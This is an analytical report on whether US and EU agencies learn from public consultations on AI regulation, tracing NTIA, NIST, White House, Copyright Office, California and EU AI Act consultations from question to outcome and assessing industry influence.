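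But a court is unlikely to make the agency act on what the nurse said, and without a published record nobody outside the room can tell whether the agency did. Holm and Goodwin work for the Center for Progressive Reform, a campaign group, but their argument about judges doesn't depend on its views. The short-lived 2023 executive order on wider consultation also asked the White House office that reviews rules to support broader participation in its own meetings with outside groups.

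### Interviews about AI policy

Most information about how AI companies influence officials is not public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues therefore conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They spoke to researchers, staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, and one current and one former congressional staffer. Four interviews were with people from European organisations. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and none of the listed interviewees was an official at a regulatory agency. The interviewees could describe how companies approach policymakers, but were less well placed to say what agency staff learned from a particular meeting.

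The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Experts picked out agenda-setting in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Ten pointed to influence over academics, and nine to companies' control of information, such as withholding details of how they trained a model. Because the experts chose from a list, these figures show which channels they recognised as important, but not how often companies used each channel or whether it worked.

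Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, giving the many industry comments on NIST's AI risk framework as a possible example. This agrees with the study of citations in AI comments, which found little sign that companies were overloading officials with references. Neither result rules out overload, partly because most of the experts interviewed did not have to read the comments as part of their jobs.

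Agenda-setting is a subtler problem, and meetings suit it better than letters do. Interviewees described companies hosting workshops for policymakers about which risks from AI matter most. One said companies kept attention on text and images, and away from police and military uses. A former congressional staffer said companies liked to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An official might leave such a workshop with many new and true facts but a worse idea of which dangers deserve attention, and that would not count as learning.

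Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that many companies which support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, companies' published submissions are a poor guide to what they tell officials in meetings, and studies that rely on those submissions will overstate industry's support for regulation.

Their test for capture is close to Carpenter's standard, and it also depends on what the public interest requires, which people disagree about. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture at the time, though many worried about industry's influence. The team cautions against concluding that capture had already happened.

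Industry funding for technical staff in government illustrates the problem. The former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The experts may have shown their colleagues that those proposals wouldn't work, or they may have brought their funders' outlook with them. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations through interviews alone, but they might by examining the rejected proposals more closely, especially if independent engineers assessed them too.

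Lists of who attended a meeting have a similar weakness. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised the AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from invited outsiders. One interviewee recalled that Schumer's top aide had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was the only company with two representatives at the first forum. The former aide's connections may have secured the extra seat, or the organisers may have wanted two people who both worked there. Either way, the attendance list doesn't show whether any senator changed their mind.

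Figures on lobbying are broader but have the same limit. The number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of those active in 2023. That year, 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. Companies had far more access than anyone else, but an official who accepted every meeting request would also meet mostly companies if most requests came from them.

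### Looking for capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for examples of industry influence. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, officials taking jobs in industry, and exaggerated claims about what AI can do. Two team members read each article and marked the mechanisms they saw. They recorded 249 instances across 89 of the articles.

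The choice of articles strongly affected the results. The first 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum, and the team deliberately filled that collection with stories about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the second. The gap probably reflects what interests researchers and what Reuters covers, since the amount of lobbying presumably didn't depend on who was reporting it. Neither group could include private meetings that no journalist heard about.

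The two readers also disagreed often. Before they discussed their answers, they marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same ones in 44, and none of the same ones in 35. In one case, a reader treated a partnership between the AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government. The team then limited that category to explicit threats and dropped the label. They settled other disagreements by discussion and left out any they could not resolve. Discussion removes careless errors, but a second team with different views about the industry might well have reached a different consensus.

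A more basic objection is that many of the 27 mechanisms can occur without any change in regulation. A company that publicly complains of unfair rules counts as "playing victim", even if officials ignore it. Ignoring and misreading existing laws also count, and were among the most common mechanisms. But a company that breaks a privacy law has not captured the regulator unless the regulator leaves it unpunished for the company's benefit.

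Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes the study less carefully, as showing that AI companies influence regulation with techniques like the tobacco industry's. The articles can show that companies used such techniques, but not whether the techniques worked.

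The list is more useful as a guide to what researchers should look for. One mechanism it includes is government adopting industry's framing of an issue. A researcher with a dated meeting log could check whether officials began using a company's phrases after meeting it, and whether officials who had not met it used them too. If both groups changed their language at the same time, the meeting was probably not the reason.

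### Private knowledge and unequal access

The best argument for closed meetings is that some useful knowledge will never appear in a public letter. Developers leave confidential material out of their replies to open RFIs, and other knowledge is hard to write down. An engineer who has run a system for years may know which warnings to ignore, but might mention this only when an official points at the screen and asks. Officials can also admit in private that they don't understand something, which is difficult at a public hearing.

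This argument justifies keeping a failure log confidential, but not hiding that the company also asked for a 72-hour deadline. Privacy also doesn't guarantee candour. A company alone with officials can speak more freely about its mistakes, but it can also make claims that nobody present can contradict. OSHA learned about structural loads at an open proceeding, where others could question the witnesses.

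But open hearings are slow. Wagner and colleagues write that OSHA may deliberate so thoroughly that it accomplishes very little, and that opponents challenge nearly all of its health standards in court even after years of hearings. An AI system could go through several versions in that time. Wagner and colleagues see more promise in parts of the FCC's approach, where the agency settles some questions, leaves others open and lets the parties answer one another between rounds. An AI regulator might similarly decide first which malfunctions developers must report, then set the reporting deadline after a year of reports.

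In 1984, an environmental group sued EPA for negotiating chemical tests with industry. The group won because EPA had not published the negotiated proposals for comment. But the judge thought negotiation was better than "blind, often impractical, bureaucratic blundering", as long as the public could comment on the result. AI agencies could apply the same principle by publishing who they met, what each party asked for and a summary that leaves out trade secrets.

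That would make influence easier to trace but would do little to balance the advice. EPA had a policy of logging its contacts and took public comments on its test rules, yet public interest groups still missed most of them. Access also tends to go to those with information. According to a practitioner's guide cited by Wagner and colleagues, EPA is particularly eager to meet affected parties who have facts to share. An agency that wants a patients' group to challenge a developer's account of its failure logs will probably have to invite the group itself, and may have to pay for an engineer to help the group read the logs.

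## US AI consultations traced from question to result

Most US consultations on AI have ended in a report, a plan or voluntary guidance, so researchers rarely have a proposed and a final rule to compare. They can still follow one consultation from its question to its result and look for other explanations of the outcome. This can show how a particular argument got into a document, but not how often that happens.

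### NTIA on audits and open models

The Commerce Department's NTIA has run two large consultations on AI. In April 2023 it asked what policies would support audits, assessments and certifications of AI systems. It published its report in March 2024 and summarised it a few months later in the endnotes to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). According to that summary, independent audits and evaluations were "central to any accountability structure", and the government should require them as needed for high-risk systems.

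Twenty corporations had asked for "risk-based" regulation, and a duty that applies only to high-risk systems fits that description. But NTIA also warned against relying solely on developers' self-assessments, which would be cheaper for most developers, so its report doesn't seem to simply copy what companies wanted.

It is just as hard to show that NTIA learned anything. NTIA had already named audits in its question, so we would expect a report in favour of audits even if the comments had no effect. Imbue had argued that making companies liable for harm would work better than audits. NTIA did recommend that agencies look at how liability rules apply to AI, but its report still focused on audits.

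The other consultation concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. An executive order of October 2023 required it, and NTIA (2024) said in the opening notice that it would use the replies for a report to the president. The notice had nine main questions, or 52 counting sub-questions, on the risks and benefits of open weights and what the government should do about them. NTIA counted 332 comments. In July 2024 it concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

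### Was it like talking to a brick wall?

*Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025), the best-known study of the open-weights consultation, is highly critical. Aaronson counted 326 comments after removing duplicates. Individuals sent 241 of them, a third anonymously. Most people answered only one or two of the questions, and a few sent tweets or artwork. Aaronson found little sign that NTIA had tried to reach people without a direct stake in the subject. Aaronson's most serious criticism is that NTIA did not respond to the comments and left all details of the public response out of its final report.

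That charge is wrong as stated. NTIA quotes or cites more than 50 commenters by name in its endnotes, often at length. It places commenters who disagree side by side, and it quotes 17 commenters on a single idea in one endnote.

The evidence better supports a narrower complaint, that nearly all the commenters NTIA names are organisations. By Aaronson's count, 85 organisations and 241 individuals took part. NTIA names roughly half of the organisations but only about four of the individuals, whom it cites on specialist points such as whether the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights. NTIA also published no summary of the replies, according to Aaronson, so a teacher or artist who wrote in could not tell from the report whether anyone had read their comment.

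Aaronson judged NTIA on a scale of participation that runs from informing the public to letting it decide. That scale doesn't measure how much an agency learns. An agency could learn a lot from the few commenters it listens to, or hold town halls in every state and learn nothing about model weights.

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares this consultation with one in Australia, which drew 510 submissions, and one in Colombia, which drew 73. Australia published a response that linked some of its plans to particular comments, but Aaronson and Moreno judged none of the three governments truly responsive.

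### What NTIA may have learned

Many commenters urged NTIA to focus on "marginal risk", meaning the extra risk that open weights create compared with closed models and with older technology such as search engines. Officials rarely make plain, dated statements that they have learned something, but NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, made one on 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period ended. In a speech quoted by Aaronson, he said the agency had "already learned" the importance of marginal risk.

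NTIA staff also seem to have thought the idea through. The commenters NTIA quotes mostly compare open models with closed ones and with older technology. NTIA added a comparison with open models that are already available, since a new release adds little danger if people can already download something equally capable.

Officials may not have needed the consultation to find the marginal-risk approach, though. NTIA had already asked how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed ones. A paper setting out the approach also appeared in February 2024, the month the consultation opened, and NTIA cites it repeatedly. At least one of its authors commented, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security referred to it in its letter. If many of the seventeen letters drew on this paper, officials received one good argument many times.

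A fact about biology is more likely to have been new to NTIA. The Johns Hopkins center told the agency that less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model trained on DNA, someone had retrained it on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. Evo's developers had chosen not to give it dangerous abilities, but the center warned that such a choice is "far from final" when a model's weights are open. Evo came out only a month before the comment period ended, so officials could easily have missed the retraining. The center also said Evo was too small to count as a dual-use foundation model under the executive order, which covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. NTIA quotes the warning about retraining and makes the point about Evo's size in a note of its own.

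This case provides good evidence that the letter contained something NTIA lacked, but weaker evidence that it changed the agency's analysis, because nobody outside NTIA has seen a draft written before the letter arrived.

The replies were also useful where commenters disagreed. NTIA had asked how long it takes for open models to catch up with closed ones. The answers it quotes vary widely:

| Commenter | How far open models were behind closed ones |
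|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group | About 18 months |
| Unlearn.AI, a company | Six months to a year behind OpenAI's models |
| Stability AI, which releases open models | Once 28 months, more recently eight to ten |
| Meta, which releases open models | Not possible to estimate in general |
| EleutherAI, an open research group | Hard to predict, because it depends on funding |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, suggested asking the developers directly, but added that they might be neither willing nor obliged to answer. NTIA then recommended that the government assess the lag itself. It also recommended that the government encourage audits and disclosures, and compel them if appropriate.

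Instead of picking one of the conflicting estimates of the lag, NTIA treated the disagreement as a sign that nobody had good data, as a careful agency should when it can't check the claims. Officials presumably thought the lag was important before they asked about it, so the comments don't fully explain the recommendation. But the range of answers gave officials a reason to measure the lag that no single comment could have.

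The comments may have had less influence on the report's overall conclusion, which was to recommend no restrictions for the time being. In December 2023, two months before the consultation opened, Davidson said the review would seek to "maximize the value of open source AI tools" while minimising the harms. The recommendation fits that aim well.

The result also suited Meta and other companies that release open models. But it was close to what the Johns Hopkins center, one of the commenters most worried about misuse, had asked for. The center wanted the government to prepare export controls on open models but not impose them yet. When commenters with such different interests can accept the same result, it is less likely that one of them swayed it. Aaronson tried to ask the staff, but NTIA cancelled the discussion.

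### NIST's risk framework: four rounds of comment

NIST consults in repeated rounds, so its work is a good test of whether more than one round helps. Congress ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The agency issued a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, drafts in March and August 2022, and the finished framework in January 2023. NIST says it received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations.

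In its March 2022 draft, NIST sorted the qualities of a trustworthy AI system into technical characteristics, "socio-technical" characteristics and guiding principles. Accuracy was in the technical group, while fairness was only a principle. In the August draft, NIST replaced the three groups with a single list of seven characteristics, and the finished framework has much the same list.

A company using the framework would probably find the reorganised list easier to work with, and people who care about fairness could point out that fairness no longer looked like an afterthought. But reorganising a document resembles the clarifications in Shapiro's study and is equally weak evidence that NIST learned more about how AI systems fail.

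Respondents to later consultations then cited the framework. The US Chamber of Commerce quoted it to NTIA in 2024. In 2025 many organisations praised it to the White House, and IAPP found that some wanted NIST to become an independent regulator. Some of the praise presumably came from organisations that had helped to shape the framework. Officials who read the praise learned that those organisations accepted the framework, but not whether it had prevented any harm.

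In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, although only a few of the organisations whose comments IAPP examined had made "woke AI" a priority.

### The misuse guidance: comparing two drafts

NIST's guidance on misuse, known as AI 800-1, is a clearer test because both drafts are public and several commenters published their requests. The voluntary guidance advises developers on how to stop people from using their models to make weapons, attack computer systems or produce sexual images of children. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025.

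NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and it lists the main changes. The institute added an appendix on measuring misuse risk and two long appendices on specific dangers, one on chemical and biological risks and the other on cyber risks. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the advice for open models, and added material for companies other than the original developer, such as cloud providers and app stores. NIST credits the comments in general but does not say which commenters asked for which changes.

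The commenters' own statements fill part of that gap. SIIA, a trade body for software companies, wanted the institute to label a practice "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the data policy centre of ITIF, a think tank, asked, among other things, for a way to report incidents and for advice on systems in which several AI agents interact. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the group's earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines.

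Some of these requests can be checked against the second draft, U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025):

| Request | What the second draft contains |
|---|---|
| Label practices "aspirational" where guidance is lacking (SIIA) | No such label, but a footnote concedes that current science may not allow developers to meet some objectives fully |
| Allow for differences between models (SIIA) | Developers may choose methods proportionate to the risks of their own models |
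| Add a way to report incidents (ITIF) | Advice that users, the public and platforms report misuse, but the overview of their roles sets up no central system |
| Cover systems of several AI agents (ITIF) | No section or appendix on the subject |

The footnote is the most interesting match. A trade body has an obvious reason to want softer guidance, but the institute could judge this point for itself. In a section of the second draft devoted to the difficulties of managing misuse, the institute explains that few techniques exist for testing safeguards under realistic conditions, and that a model may look dangerous in a cheap test but not in a more rigorous one. If that is right, simply telling developers to meet every objective would have been misleading.

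The changes for open models are also easy to check. In the first draft, the institute asked developers to manage the risk that someone would steal a model, which makes little sense for a model that anyone may download. In the second draft, the objective is to protect the model from unauthorised access "if necessary". The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta that promotes open AI, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The alliance may well have influenced this change, but officials did not have to trust it to see that the original wording didn't suit open models. An agency can learn from an argument like this even when the commenter has a large stake, because the agency can test the reasoning without seeing the commenter's data.

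The Center for AI Policy, which wanted strong safeguards, and the AI Alliance, which wanted room for open development, both said the agency had adopted their recommendations. This is slight evidence against capture by either group. But both had a reason to tell their supporters that the agency had listened, so their claims are weak evidence that it did until someone compares their letters with the drafts line by line.

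### What else could explain the second draft

A national security memorandum on AI is another likely cause of two of the largest additions. The president issued it on 24 October 2024, after the comments on the first draft had come in, and it told the institute to publish guidance on testing models, including for chemical, biological and cyber risks. The institute cites the memorandum on the first page of the second draft. The chemical and biological appendix runs to 16 pages, compared with about 20 for the main text. The institute would probably have written something like this appendix even if nobody had commented.

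The emphasis on marginal risk could have come from NTIA, which belongs to the same department and had published its report on open models in July 2024. If so, one agency's consultation later helped another, and a reader who compared only the two drafts of AI 800-1 would wrongly credit the comments on the first draft. Staff had also begun testing companies' models themselves in late 2024, which may have taught them more about measurement than the comments did.

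Commenters therefore most plausibly caused the smaller changes: the concession about the limits of the science, the fix for open models, and perhaps the advice to other companies in the supply chain. These are improvements, and the institute would have had trouble getting them from a request for information, because people can notice that an objective makes no sense for open models only after it has been written.

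Each round gave people something new and more specific to react to, as with the risk framework. This is evidence for repeating consultations in that way, but not for asking the same broad questions every year. A second round of comments on AI 800-1 closed in March 2025, but by then the new president had revoked the executive order behind the guidance. Commenters may have had less reason to spend money on a careful reply, and officials may have had less freedom to act on one.

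### The Action Plan compared with its submissions

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan has no force of law, though the president signed three executive orders to carry out parts of it. IAPP compared the plan with the replies from 755 organisations and sorted its contents by whether they matched what many of the organisations had said.

| Subject | What organisations commonly said | What the plan did |
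|---|---|---|
| Education and training | Invest in AI literacy and retraining | Supported both |
| Energy and data centres | Expand the power supply and infrastructure | Supported this, and went further by cutting environmental rules |
| Work with industry and universities | Share data and develop standards together | Supported this |
| Copyright | Many worried about training on protected work | Left it out |
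| Privacy | Pass a national law | Left it out |
| High-risk uses | Set some guardrails | Set none |

The matches are on subjects that few people oppose, and the president had already acted on one of them, energy. He declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, more than two weeks before the White House published its request for comments. The plan would very probably have promised more power stations even if no company had mentioned them.

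IAPP treats other parts of the plan as the administration's own ideas, including the campaign against "woke AI", a review of past Federal Trade Commission investigations, and pressure on states through federal funding. But a theme that is uncommon among 755 organisations can still matter a great deal to a few of them. OpenAI, Meta and Google had all asked for federal law to override state AI laws. The plan directs agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money, which partly gives the three companies what they wanted. A count of common themes would miss the influence of a few powerful commenters, and it would also miss a useful fact submitted by a single nurse.

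That does not prove the companies caused it. The White House had already backed an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws and may have agreed with the companies from the start.

Nearly all of the individuals who replied wrote about copyright, but the White House's plan does not mention it. Trump did raise the subject in the speech that launched the plan, arguing that copyright should not go so far as to hold back innovation. So the White House knew about the objection, and the president, at least, disagreed with it. Thousands of letters showed how strongly illustrators and writers felt, but they did not change the White House's position.

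Organisations did not get everything they asked for either. Many companies and civil society groups wanted a national privacy law, but IAPP notes that the plan doesn't propose any legislation. A White House office can't pass a law, so this omission is less informative than the plan's omission of high-risk uses, which agencies could have addressed on their own.

The available evidence does not show that the White House learned anything from the consultation. Nobody has identified a fact in the plan that the White House did not already know, or an analysis that it changed because of a reply. Replies may have informed the plan in ways that are not publicly visible, for example in the technical passages on power grids. But the plan reads more like a set of existing priorities with some popular requests added than like the product of an inquiry.

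### How the question shapes the answer

One of the plan's recommendations led to the September 2025 request about rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy sensibly reasoned that many rules predate modern AI and assume a human does the work. For instance, a rule that requires a person's signature on every page of an inspection record may serve no purpose once a machine keeps the record.

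The question was also more specific than the one about the Action Plan. Officials who want to repeal or rewrite a rule need to know which rule it is, what it costs and whom it affects. Replies to an open question about priorities rarely include this information.

But a one-sided question can mislead officials even if every answer is true. Suppose officials ask which rules hinder AI, and one rule requires a doctor to confirm each diagnosis that an AI system makes. A hospital can report that this takes its doctors 2,000 hours a year. The patients who benefit are those whose wrong diagnosis a doctor caught, and most of them will never know that the rule helped them. Officials would get an accurate figure for the time the rule takes, with no evidence of its benefits to weigh against it.

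The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objected to the way the office had framed its request. Because the request included the word "unnecessarily", respondents could still argue that a rule was necessary. But they would have had to guess which rules companies would challenge and gather evidence for each, while a company only had to describe its own problem.

Wording can also bias answers in the opposite direction. In 2023, NTIA asked people how audits should work, so those who thought audits were a poor idea had to argue against the premise. Its questions on open models were more balanced because they asked about benefits as well as risks. In reply, the child-safety group Thorn described how people use open models to make abusive images of children, OpenAI explained how keeping its weights private had helped it stop state-backed hackers, and companies such as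 Databricks argued for openness. This balance required a list of 52 questions, which most people did not finish.

The office could have added a question to its 2025 request asking what harm a rule prevents and how the respondent knows. It could also have asked hospitals and other users of AI for cases in which a rule had caught a mistake. An agency could measure the effect of its wording by sending two versions of a question to random halves of a mailing list and comparing the replies. Without steps like these, an agency can tell from a large number of complaints that a rule burdens someone, but not that the country would be better off without it.

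### Summaries, footnotes and lists of changes

Agencies differ in how much they explain after a consultation. In June 2026 the health department published a summary of the replies to its request about AI in clinical care. The summary acknowledges the replies and lets respondents check whether officials understood them, but it does not show whether the department learned from them. To find that out, a researcher would have to check whether later decisions on payment or safety were based on anything in the replies.

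The Copyright Office held four listening sessions in the spring of 2023, on writing, visual art, film and music. That August it opened a written inquiry, which drew more than 10,000 comments. It published its reports in parts, starting in July 2024. Their footnotes cite individual comments throughout, so a reader can often trace a point to the person who made it.

After the consultation, the US Copyright Office recommended a new federal law on digital replicas, which are realistic fakes of a person's voice or appearance. Performers could describe firsthand how such fakes affected their work, which the office would have had trouble learning from its own files. The office's position on whether someone can own the copyright in a picture made by typing a prompt changed little. Its March 2023 guidance said that a prompt alone was generally not enough, and its January 2025 report agreed. The office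 may have already made up its mind, or it may have weighed the opposing comments and found them weak. It published its reasoning, so readers can judge for themselves.

Artists had raised many of the same worries with the White House office that was writing a plan for American dominance in AI. They had much more success with the Copyright Office, which suggests that the choice of agency can matter as much as the quality of a letter.

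California has the most useful record for tracing how a consultation affected the result. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report on how the state should govern the most advanced models. They published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and published the final report in June with an account of what the feedback had changed. Readers can check that account against the two versions, which they can't do when an agency says only that stakeholder input improved its work. But the experts chose what to include in the account, and could have left out a change that a powerful commenter had pressed for in private.

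In September 2025 Newsom signed a law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, in line with the report's recommendations. Legislators had been negotiating with companies and campaigners for months by then, so the law doesn't prove that the experts' consultation worked.

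## EU AI consultations traced from question to result

The US consultations above mostly ended in voluntary guidance, but the EU's led to a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission consulted before drafting the law, after publishing the proposal, and again when it had to explain what the finished text meant.

### From the White Paper to the proposed law

The first large consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020. It accompanied the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which discussed ideas for promoting AI and options for regulating it. The news outlet Science|Business reported 1,215 responses. *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), by the electronics industry association AENEAS, gives a total of over 1,250, including position papers submitted without a completed questionnaire.

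The Commission's explanatory memorandum to the 2021 proposal breaks down the 1,215 replies by type of respondent. Individuals sent 406, companies and business associations 352, civil society groups and unions 160, academic institutions 152, public authorities 73 and others 72. Business sent 29 percent of the replies, and no group sent a majority.

*AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) used the Commission's consultations on AI regulation to compare what different groups wanted. Every type of organisation had concerns about AI and supported some form of regulation. Businesses worried less about AI's dangers than other groups and preferred laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector, where companies had more to lose.

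Officials could have guessed most of this before they asked. Companies' acceptance of regulation is more informative because it seems to go against their interests, though it may still serve them. A single European law may suit a company better than 27 national ones, and a large firm can afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival.

The Commission's position on live facial recognition changed after the consultation. In the White Paper, it took no position on whether to ban the technology in public places and promised a broad debate. In April 2021, it proposed to ban police from using it in public, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child.

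The questionnaire had included a direct question about this. According to the Commission's report on the replies, 28 percent of respondents wanted a general ban in public spaces, and 29 percent wanted EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used the technology there. Only 6 percent thought no further rules were necessary. The replies made it politically easier for the Commission to act, but most respondents had not chosen a ban, and the Commission's ban was narrower than the one the 28 percent wanted.

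The idea of a ban also predated the consultation. A draft of the White Paper that leaked in January 2020 had suggested a temporary ban of three to five years, which the Commission then removed. Shortly before the 2021 proposal, members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to demand a ban. The replies may have helped officials who already favoured a ban. The Commission learned from them how people felt about facial recognition, which is political information, but there is no sign that they changed its understanding of how often the systems misidentify people.

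The Commission took feedback on the proposal itself until August 2021 and received about 300 responses. Their effect is hard to trace by comparing texts, as researchers do with US rules, because the Commission does not write the final version of an EU law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended the proposal for more than two years, and organisations could lobby both directly.

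### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) records that Parliament and the Council added one later. It became one of the most disputed parts of the law. If consultation helps governments see what is coming, these models should have featured in the 2020 and 2021 consultations.

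Information about general-purpose AI was available at the time. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model that could write, translate and answer questions, in May 2020, while the White Paper consultation was still open. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked lawmakers to deal with systems with many purposes in its response to the 2021 proposal. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the Council's presidency circulated a text that mentioned general-purpose systems.

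The consultation brought in a useful warning, but the Commission had built both the White Paper and the proposal around applications. The options for regulation focused on "high-risk applications", and an official who sorted the replies by application would have had no category for a comment about a model with no fixed use.

The companies that knew most about general-purpose AI models had little reason to draw attention to them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels, describes in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) how US technology companies sought exemptions for the models once legislators had noticed them. Its later report, *Byte by byte*, says that ChatGPT turned the models into the Act's "hot potato", after much of the debate had been about which applications to regulate. Legislators seem to have learned more about general-purpose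 AI from a product that millions of people could try than from two rounds of written consultation.

### What counts as AI

The finished Act left some of its most basic terms unclear, including "AI system". If a program falls outside the definition, the Act's rules for AI systems don't apply to it. In late 2024 the Commission asked stakeholders about this definition and the practices the Act bans, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. It asked for practical examples that it could use in its guidelines.

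*Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), which the Brussels think tank CEPS wrote under contract to the Commission, gives the share of replies from each type of respondent. The numbers below are calculated from those shares and a total of about 383 replies.

| Type of respondent | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry organisation (other than the types below) | 80 | 20.9% |
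| Provider of an AI system | 58 | 15.1% |
| Civil society organisation | 54 | 14.1% |
| Other | 51 | 13.3% |
| Deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) | 43 | 11.2% |
| Academia | 41 | 10.7% |
| Public authority | 31 | 8.1% |
| Citizen | 22 | 5.7% |

Industry organisations, providers and deployers made up 47.2 percent, compared with 29 percent for business in 2020. The share of individuals fell from a third to about 6 percent. This fits the prediction that participation becomes more lopsided as the subject gets more technical, since the later questionnaire had 88 questions and the White Paper had raised broader ones. However, the categories are not identical, and the Commission aimed the later consultation more at stakeholders than at the general public.

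Officials could not expect providers and deployers to correct each other on what counts as AI. The two often have opposed interests, because deployers have to rely on what providers sell, but on this question their interests align. A bank that uses a scoring program and the company that sold it both have fewer obligations if the program doesn't count as AI.

Respondents rated how much each part of the definition needed explaining, on a scale from 1 to 10. The phrase about a system that "infers" how to produce its outputs got a 10 from 142 of them, while 125 gave "machine-based" a 1. Officials learned from these ratings where readers were confused. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners who tried to classify systems under the Act, independently found that they often struggled to decide whether the definition covered a system, so the confusion was real and not just something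 companies claimed to get a narrower law.

Many respondents wanted the guidelines to exclude systems that follow fixed human-written rules, along with simple statistical methods such as logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from past data. The Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". That passage mentions linear and logistic regression, but readers could disagree about which uses it exempts.

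The replies cannot explain the exclusion of systems based only on rules written by people, because the Act's preamble already said that the definition should not cover them. The replies are more likely to have had some influence on the passage about regression.

It is less clear that it made the Commission's picture more accurate. According to CEPS, respondents argued that such models have fixed parameters and do not learn after deployment. But the same is true of many large neural networks, so the argument would exclude far more than its supporters intended. If a bank fits a logistic regression to 200,000 past loans and uses it to reject applicants, the model has learned its pattern from data and can repeat any unfairness in the old decisions. Credit scoring is among the Act's high-risk uses, and banks and a banking federation were among the respondents.

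According to CEPS, some respondents warned that developers could escape the rules by describing AI systems as traditional software. Whether a simple model should count as AI is partly a choice about which risks to regulate, so a firm's technical description can't settle it.

Respondents mainly asked for clearer wording on banned practices. 204 wanted the Commission to explain the part of the manipulation ban that covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and many wanted it to separate lawful persuasion from illegal manipulation, which the guidelines do. Like Shapiro's clarifications to US rules, this distinction helps people comply but doesn't show that officials learned how manipulation works.

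The Commission's request for concrete examples had mixed results. About a quarter of respondents said they knew of an AI system that met every condition of the manipulation ban, and 39 percent did not answer. The examples included the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which officials had known about since 2018. More specific examples, such as software that assesses refugees' eligibility or infers customers' emotions, were probably more useful because they gave the Commission real borderline cases to test its wording on.

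People outside the Commission had trouble checking this at the time. The consultation closed on 11 December 2024 and the guidelines followed about eight weeks later, but the Commission published the CEPS analysis only in May 2025 (MLex, *Stakeholder inputs on AI Act's bans, AI definition released by EU Commission*, 2025). Officials may have seen it earlier. The correspondence in Lanamäki (2025), *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines*, shows that a Finnish researcher had to file an access-to-documents request to get the submissions from industry bodies and academics. About 85 percent of respondents had already agreed to let the Commission publish their reply with at least their organisation's name.

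### How the code of practice came about

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models were relatively vague because these models were added to the Act so late. A code of practice was meant to fill in the details. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it get a lighter administrative burden and more certainty that they are complying with the law.

Drafting began in September 2024. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. There were about 1,000 participants, according to Euronews (2025). The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. After each draft, participants could comment at meetings or send written comments, normally within two weeks.

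Developers of general-purpose models also attended separate workshops with the experts who chaired the groups. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl investigated these workshops using leaked lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that nearly half of the invited developers were US companies, and that about 350 other organisations had no access. Sources told the investigators that participants never received the promised minutes.

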